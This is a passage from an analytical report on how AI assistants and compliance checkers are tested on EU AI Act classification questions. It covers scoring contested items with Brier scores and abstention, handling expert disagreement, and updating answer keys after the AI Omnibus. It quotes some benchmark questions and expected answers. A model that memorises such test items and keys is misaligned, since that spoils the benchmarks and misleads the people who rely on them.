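They may have been more cautious than necessary for the easier products. A report that called an ordinary spam filter high-risk would be wrong on any reading of the Act, and the team could have counted such reports. A count for the online shop would have been less meaningful. Article 50(1) applies to providers, so a shop that only uses another company's chatbot may have no transparency duty.

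Auditors can still learn a good deal about a checker without an authoritative set of correct answers. They can enter the same facts into several checkers and look for contradictory results, though tools that agree may share a mistake. They can repeat a test to see whether the result changes, which is easier if users can save their answers and the checker's reasoning. They can also enter contradictory facts to see whether the checker flags them. Tao and colleagues found no explicit check on users' answers in any of the twelve tools, so a company that misunderstands "biometric identification" can follow the wrong path to the end without a warning.

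### TAI Scan, a research checker

The Greek team that generated the test scenarios also built a compliance checker, mainly for small companies without lawyers. *TAI Scan Tool* (2025) presents it as an alternative to long questionnaires, whose rules are hard to maintain. Users first tick boxes about the definition of an AI system, banned practices, high-risk uses and exemptions. They then enter only their role and short descriptions of the system's domain, type, input data and intended use. A RAG system searches the Act and returns a risk level with a list of relevant articles, recitals and annexes.

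On the website, users reach the second step only if they have not selected a prohibited or high-risk practice. The RAG system can therefore catch risks that a user overlooked, but it never assesses a system that the user has correctly identified as high-risk. The developers had to bypass the website to test it on such systems.

They tried four scenarios: real-time remote biometric identification, a system that manages digital infrastructure (once for its provider and once for its deployer), and the behaviour of characters in a video game. The risk level matched the expected one in all four.

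The expected level for the biometric scenario is probably wrong. The scenario concerns a provider, and the developers expected "prohibited". But Article 5(1)(h) bans only "the use" of real-time biometric identification systems for law enforcement, whereas the point before it, on biometric categorisation, also bans placing systems on the market. A provider that sells a real-time identification system without using it does not breach point (h), even if its customer is the police. The published description of the scenario does not mention law enforcement either. The tool was therefore credited for an answer that probably misreads the Act, an error that can be found from the text without a court's interpretation.

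The lists of articles are less convincing than the risk levels. All four lists include Articles 9, 12, 13 and 14, which apply only to high-risk systems. Both lists for the infrastructure system omit Article 6, which determines whether it is high-risk. The provider's list includes Article 27, which applies to deployers, and the deployer's list includes Article 16, which applies to providers.

For the video game, the tool returned ten articles, all about high-risk systems. The developers suggest that the model used them for comparison before deciding the game was low-risk. A game studio that mistook the list for its legal duties would write technical documentation and plan human oversight for its characters, although the Act requires neither.

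## How to score a question the law has not settled

A reader can tell from the Act that a game studio need not write technical documentation for its characters, but not whether the bank's hiring data satisfy Article 10. A benchmark that gives one mark for one accepted answer treats these two questions alike. It would be fairer to record what supports each answer before choosing how to score it.

### What supports the answer

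Most questions about the Act fit one of five descriptions.

| Support for the answer | Example | Sensible scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit text | Which paragraph tells a provider to document its reasons for an exemption? (Article 6(4)) | One right answer |
| Clear application | Is an ordinary spam filter high-risk? (No) | One right answer |
| Official guidance that does not bind courts | Is a tool that shows recruiters the five best applicants exempt? (No, according to the Commission's draft) | One answer, attributed to the guidance |
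| Contested application | Is a CV database exempt if it lists the most relevant CVs first? | Several answers, each with its reasons |
| Awaiting a ruling | Does Annex III cover accident software used by a court's expert? | A forecast |

A question can be difficult even when the legal text supports its answer. Most assistants failed regenold's question about the gas contractor, although the duties they missed are in the text.

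Some steps in a question can also be better supported than others. Annex III plainly lists the ranking tool's use, but the reason the tool gets no exemption depends on draft guidelines or on how broadly one reads "profiling". If the designer asks about these steps separately, a model can earn the mark for the first even when the second is in doubt.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,042 questions in which every multiple-choice item has a documented legal basis, such as an article or a ruling. A benchmark on the AI Act should also record the legal authority of each source, so that the answer key distinguishes Article 6(4) from an example in a draft guideline.

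### The core and the edge of a rule

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote that the words of a rule have a core of settled meaning and, around it, a "penumbra" where it is uncertain whether they apply. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but people can argue about an electric toy car. Likewise, the words "evaluate candidates" in Annex III plainly cover a program that scores applicants from 1 to 100. It is less clear whether they cover a search function that puts some CVs above others.

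Hart thought that a judge deciding a case at the edge of a rule has to choose between readings, and so makes a little law. Ronald Dworkin, his best-known critic, argued that even hard cases almost always have a right answer. The dispute makes little practical difference to an answer key, because even if Dworkin was right, whoever writes the key cannot prove to a competent colleague that their answer about the CV database is right.

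The AI Act leaves many borderline cases because classifying a system often takes more than matching a product to a list. Gasiola and colleagues point out that many of the criteria are abstract and need further evaluation. To apply the ban on exploiting vulnerable people, for example, someone must assess how likely a particular system is to cause significant harm. Article 6(3) also requires assessing the risk a system poses in its specific use.

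The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but "probability" is ambiguous. Suppose the screening tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 10,000 because of a disability, and the bank receives 50,000 applications a year. The probability of harm is 0.01% for each application. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one applicant suffers this harm during the year is more than 99%.

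"Combination" is no clearer. If one system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm of severity 1,000, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of causing harm of severity 1, multiplying probability by severity gives 0.01 and 0.1, so the system with the mild harm looks riskier. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act fits a method that puts severity first, which would give priority to the system with the severe harm. They found no specific method for calculating risk in the Act's impact assessment or in the Commission's 2025 guidelines. Two experts could therefore agree on every fact about a system and still classify it differently.

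### Two keys that disagree about "limited risk"

Some disagreements between answer keys are about terminology rather than borderline cases. In the dataset by Davvetas and colleagues, "limited" is the only accepted label for 84 scenarios. One of regenold's questions asks for all the risk categories in the Act, and under its criterion, an answer that mentions "limited risk" should also explain that this is not a legal definition. Virgolin and colleagues report that answers to this question failed in 33 of 48 judgments. Ansvar AI, one of the two best assistants overall, lost the mark for writing "limited/transparency-risk" without the explanation.

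A model could satisfy both answer keys by picking "limited" when it must choose from a list and explaining the term when it can. But training an assistant on the Greek labels would teach it to present four categories as the law, which regenold's judge would penalise.

No article of the Act defines a limited-risk category, so the text settles this conflict in favour of regenold's criterion. The disagreement between the two benchmarks does not make the question contested. The Greek dataset could avoid the problem by replacing its four labels with three questions: whether the Act bans the practice, whether the system is high-risk, and whether Article 50 applies. For a screening tool with a chatbot, the answers would be no, yes and yes.

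### One disputed item, five ways to score it

The CV database is a better candidate for special treatment. Suppose a benchmark describes it as a program that lists the CVs matching the requirements a recruiter types in, with the most relevant first. Three invented experts choose a label and rate from 1 to 5 how likely the system is to be high-risk.

| Expert | Label | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
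| A | High-risk | 5 | The order determines whose CV the recruiter reads |
| B | High-risk | 4 | Judging relevance is a way of evaluating candidates |
| C | Not high-risk | 2 | Searching is preparatory, and the recruiter sets the requirements |

#### Majority and median

The majority label is "high-risk", so a model that answers "not high-risk" gets no mark, whether it gives C's reason or believes that recruitment is missing from Annex III. Only the belief about Annex III is demonstrably wrong, because Annex III lists recruitment.

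The median rating is 4, which hides C's dissent, as the median did with the ratings of 1, 5 and 5 in *AIReg-Bench*.

#### The full distribution

A designer can keep the dissent by asking the model for a probability and comparing it with all three labels. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, does this with squared differences:

B = [(p − o₁)² + (p − o₂)² + (p − o₃)²] ÷ 3

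Here *p* is the model's probability that the system is high-risk. Each *o* is 1 if that expert chose "high-risk" and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A model with *p* = 1 matches A and B but not C, so its score is (0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33.

| Model's probability of "high-risk" | Against the majority label | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Right | 0.33 |
| 67% | Right | 0.22 |
| 20% | Wrong | 0.44 |
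| 0% | Wrong | 0.67 |

The model that reports 67% gets the best score because 67% of the experts chose "high-risk". No model can score below 0.22 on this item, since no single probability matches all three experts' answers. The designer can subtract that minimum from every score so that a model is not penalized for the experts' disagreement.

Three experts are a very small panel, though. A fourth would change the share to 75% or 50%, and the ideal answer with it. The share of experts who hold a view is also not the probability that a court will adopt it.

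Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, similarly distinguish two kinds of calibration. A model's confidence can match how often it is right, or it can match how divided people are. To study the second kind, they collected judges' votes from the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court. About 7% of 17,604 votes on alleged violations were split, and the models' confidence matched the judges' divisions only to a limited extent.

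At that court the majority vote is a binding decision, and the split adds information about how hard the case was, but a majority of three lawyers has no legal force. The judges of the Court of Justice deliberate in secret and publish no dissents, so even after they rule on the AI Act, nobody outside the Court will know whether the vote was close.

#### Conditional answers

Some of the doubt about the CV database comes from not knowing how the program works out relevance. An answer key can give a model marks for identifying that missing fact and saying what follows from each possibility. "It depends on the context" would earn nothing, but "Not necessarily", which regenold's key rejects on two questions, would earn the marks if the right conditions came after it.

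The tester can then supply the fact and ask again. If the program only sorts CVs by date of arrival, the model should conclude that it resembles the exempt database in the Commission's draft. If the program predicts who would do well in the job, it resembles the ranking tool, which is high-risk. A model that keeps hedging after it has the fact should lose marks.

This won't remove every dispute. A and C could disagree even when the facts are complete, for example if relevance means the number of search terms that appear in a CV. For such an item, the designer has to return to the distribution of opinions.

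#### Abstention

A benchmark can also let the model decline to answer. Suppose it awards 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*c* for a wrong answer. A model that thinks its answer has probability *p* of being right expects *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points, so it should answer only if:

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, a model should answer only when it is at least 75% confident, so a model that considers "high-risk" 67% likely should abstain. If the penalty is 1 point, the threshold falls to 50% and the same model should answer. The penalty therefore determines how cautious a model has to be, and the designer should set it to reflect what a wrong answer would cost a company.

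The formula assumes that the key contains a right answer, but whether a contested item has one is in doubt. Reporting separate abstention rates for settled and contested questions is simpler. A model that abstains on 5% of the settled questions and 80% of the contested ones would be useful to a compliance officer. If a model abstains on 40% of both, its abstentions don't indicate where the law is uncertain. Counting hedge words, as in the audit of compliance checkers, cannot distinguish these two models.

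### Could the third expert simply be wrong?

Distribution scoring assumes that expert C has a defensible view. A serious objection is that C may have been tired or misread the question, in which case the scoring rewards models for reproducing a mistake. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) cites research that traces disagreement to three main sources: the annotators, their instructions and the concepts themselves. Only disagreement about the concepts suggests that the law is uncertain.

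When annotators disagree, dataset creators usually produce a single "gold" label and discard the rest. In *I beg to differ*, Braun (2023) reviewed how creators of legal datasets handle this and found that every dataset he analysed had removed all traces of disagreement. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, an arbiter could overrule annotators even after they had settled their disagreement themselves.

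An experiment with EU legislation gives a better idea of how much disagreement comes from error. In *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (Van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy, 2024), eight law students marked features such as prohibitions and powers in 200 provisions. The students then learned where they disagreed, but not what the others had marked, and could revise their work. One of the researchers then arbitrated the remaining conflicts. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha at each stage.

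| Feature | First attempt | After students' revision | After arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Powers | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

Much of the disagreement about prohibitions was probably error, because a second look removed a good deal of it. The second look helped far less with powers. The students could not reliably tell a power from an obligation in sentences such as "Member States shall establish a legal and administrative framework". Van Dijck and colleagues partly blame the guidelines for this. They also suspect that the arbiter, besides correcting mistakes, imposed his own interpretation.

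The students sometimes disagreed with themselves too. When they labelled 20 of the provisions again, one student's two sets of labels for if-then statements matched no better than chance, although that student had agreed fairly well with the others. The researchers conclude that students saw several solutions as justified, but inattention is hard to rule out with only 20 provisions.

Much of the disagreement in *AIReg-Bench* came from two annotators, one who leaned 0.917 points towards strictness and one who leaned 0.600 points towards leniency. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786 instead of 0.651. The team reasonably kept their scores, because a consistent lean is not a careless error and may reflect a different view of what the Act requires, or just a different use of the scale. Scores varied most on Articles 10 and 15, which set open-ended standards for data and accuracy, as Hart's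 account would predict.

#### Disputed items and models' mistakes

*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) used French court decisions to test whether expert disagreement predicts which items models get wrong. If the disagreement were only noise, it should predict those errors poorly. Two legally trained annotators judged whether a passage applied a particular article of the Civil Code without naming it. They disagreed on 339 of 1,015 items, and a third annotator decided those.

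The researchers' best classifier, a combination of four models, wrongly reported an application 66 times, and 45 of these errors were on disputed items. Disputed items made up one third of all items but more than half of the cases in which this error was possible, so error rates are a fairer comparison than counts. The rates were 14.3% on disputed items and 8.4% on the others.

The classifier was also no less confident when it was wrong on disputed items. Its calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.30 on disputed items and 0.15 on the others. The models were much smaller than current commercial ones, which may do better. Still, a benchmark should test whether a model abstains on the right questions before anyone relies on the model's confidence.

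Floro and colleagues mention Hart's core and penumbra as a possible explanation but do not claim to prove it. A disputed passage may be legally ambiguous, or it may just be badly written and hard for both people and models to understand.

#### Removing errors but keeping disputes

A benchmark on the AI Act can adopt the useful part of these procedures:

1. Each expert answers alone, names the provision relied on and gives a reason.
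2. Experts learn that they disagree, but not how, and may revise their answers.
3. The designer removes an answer only if the text of the Act contradicts the reason given for it.
4. The key keeps every remaining answer, along with its reason.

If C had written that recruitment is not in Annex III, the designer would remove the answer because Annex III lists it. C actually argued that searching is a preparatory task. The designer keeps that answer because Article 6(3) exempts preparatory tasks and no court has decided which tasks count as preparatory. The designer still has to judge which answers to remove, so the benchmark should publish the removed answers too.

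### How a key goes out of date

Even a unanimous answer key can become wrong when the law changes. Virgolin and colleagues based regenold's key on the law as of 1 May 2026 and excluded later amendments. The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, but the competition ran until about mid-August. Some assistants may therefore have answered under the amended law, and two of the baselines searched the web.

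One question is whether the Act fully applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before 2 August 2026, and what the position is for general-purpose AI systems. activeMind.legal's *Article 111* reproduces the original wording. Under that wording, the Act applied to these older high-risk systems only if their design changed significantly from that date, apart from special rules for public authorities and for the EU's large databases in Annex X. The ban on prohibited practices applied regardless.

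The AI Omnibus replaced the fixed date with the date on which the high-risk rules start to apply, as the amended text from the Future of Life Institute shows. For the bank's screening tool, that is 2 December 2027. The effect depends on when the company sells the tool and when it changes it:

| History of the screening tool | High-risk rules under the original Act | After the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
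| On sale in June 2026, never changed | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| On sale in June 2026, significantly redesigned in March 2027 | Apply | Do not apply |
| First sold in January 2027, never changed | Apply | Do not apply |
| First sold in January 2028 | Apply | Apply |

On this question, assistants most often failed the criterion about the special rules for public authorities and Annex X, and that criterion is still valid. A system sold before August 2026 is still an older system, and both special rules remain. But an answer that gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which redesigns count is now wrong.

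The other half of the question has changed more. A new paragraph of Article 111 sets a December 2026 deadline for older generators to mark synthetic content, and the text published by Eduverse expressly includes general-purpose AI systems. The question now has a direct answer that nobody could have put in the answer key in May.

An updated answer key would still leave some cases uncertain. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, warns that the amending regulation does not explain which changes to an older system count as significant. A recital in the original Act, available on Mishcon de Reya's website, equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act does define. But that definition refers to changes the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment, and a tool sold before the rules applied may never have had such an assessment.

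#### Provisions that moved

The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) affects at least two more of regenold's questions. One asks when Article 10(5) lets a provider process sensitive data to detect bias. The AI Omnibus deleted that paragraph and put similar rules in Article 4a. Most assistants failed the criterion on compliance with data protection law. That criterion remains valid, but a current answer should cite the new article.

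The other is the industrial robot manufacturer's question, for which the answer key lists Articles 43(3) and 71(1) as the expected references. Now that the AI Omnibus has moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, neither article applies directly to the robot's AI module. The manufacturer may still not need a separate assessment under the Act, but for a different reason. A model that gave the current reason would be marked as missing both references.

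### Keys with dates and versions

The simplest fix is to put a date in the question. No later amendment can change the correct answer to "As of 1 May 2026, does the Act apply to a high-risk system already on the market?" Asking the same question as of 1 December 2026 then tests whether the assistant knows that Article 111 changed. An assistant that gives the same answer about redesigns both times has probably learned only one version of the article.

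The key needs matching entries. For the question about older systems, they might look like this:

| Field | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Law as of | 1 May 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| Redesigns count from | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Extra time to mark synthetic content | None | Until 2 December 2026, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
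| Support | Explicit text | Explicit text |
| Still contested | What counts as a significant change | What counts as a significant change |

A designer can find the entries that need a new version by comparing the references in the key with a marked-up copy of the law. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks additions in green and deletions in red, and gives the date of the last update. A search for references to deleted or replaced paragraphs would have found the questions about Article 10(5) and the robot. It could miss answers that depend on a definition changed elsewhere, so someone still has to read the answers.

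By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which high-risk requirements it will limit for certain Annex I products, where other product laws already give equal protection. Changes to its guidance are less predictable. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Commission may update its guidelines on high-risk classification as appropriate. An answer that rests on those guidelines may therefore need several versions.

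Researchers should treat court rulings differently from amendments. The AI Omnibus changed the law from July 2026 but did not change the answer for May. A ruling on what "significant change" means would normally be retroactive, so it could correct both answers. Each entry therefore needs two dates, one for the law it describes and one for when somebody last checked the entry. Researchers should also keep the models' original answers so that they can mark them again after a ruling.

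### Pending cases as forecasts

If a question is already before the Court of Justice, researchers can ask models to predict the ruling, store the predictions and score them when the Court rules. This tests the models against an authoritative answer, which a panel of experts cannot provide. The Bulgarian case about an expert's accident software is the best current candidate.

Since the Court leaves the facts to the national judge, "Is this software high-risk?" might never get a direct answer. A better question is whether the Court will hold that point 8 of Annex III can cover software used by a court-appointed expert. The possible outcomes are yes, no and no answer, and the Brier score for a single forecast adds up the squared errors over all three:

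B = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + (p₃ − o₃)²

This time each *o* is 1 for the outcome that occurs and 0 for the others, and scores run from 0 to 2. Suppose Model A gives 10% to "yes", 25% to "no" and 65% to "no answer", while Model B gives 10% to "yes", 80% to "no" and 10% to "no answer".

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| No | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| No answer | 0.20 | 1.46 |

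If the Court declines to answer, Model A scores much better, but only because it predicted procedure better. Model B may be just as good at interpreting Annex III. To separate the two skills, researchers can also ask each model how the Court would rule if it did answer. Model A's figures imply a 71% chance of no, and Model B's imply 89%. Researchers would score these forecasts only if the Court answered the question.

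The Court of Justice may well not answer the question being forecast. It has already rejected one reference that mentioned the Act as inadmissible, and the accident case raises provisions that do not yet apply. The Court can also reword a national court's question or decide the case on a narrower ground. The rules for settling each forecast should cover these possibilities in advance, or researchers will be tempted to choose the reading that suits their favourite model.

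By early December 2026, at most two references about the Act were pending before the Court of Justice, both from the same court in Sofia. A model that guessed yes or no at random would get both rulings right a quarter of the time. It will take years of rulings to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, and the disputes that reach the Court may be quite unlike the ones companies face every day.

The Commission's final guidelines will probably provide results to score predictions against sooner than court rulings will. Models could predict, for instance, whether the Commission will keep the recruitment tool with the top five candidates as an example of a high-risk system. This would test how well models anticipate the Commission, which is useful to a company even though a court could later disagree.

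Researchers need to collect forecasts before a ruling, because a model trained afterward may have the ruling in its training data, and one with web access can look it up. They also need to record the exact model and date, and publish a timestamped copy of the predictions. They should note whether the Advocate General, who advises the Court in some cases, had already given an opinion, since the judges often follow it.

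Ordinary test questions can leak into training data too. Regenold published its questions and scoring code after the competition, so others can check the answer key, but future models can also train on it. If a model answers "no" in 2027 to the question about decision-making patterns, it may have analysed Article 6(3), or it may have been trained on the criterion that rejects "not necessarily". New questions with slightly different facts, such as a program that also evaluates the recruiters, would help show which.
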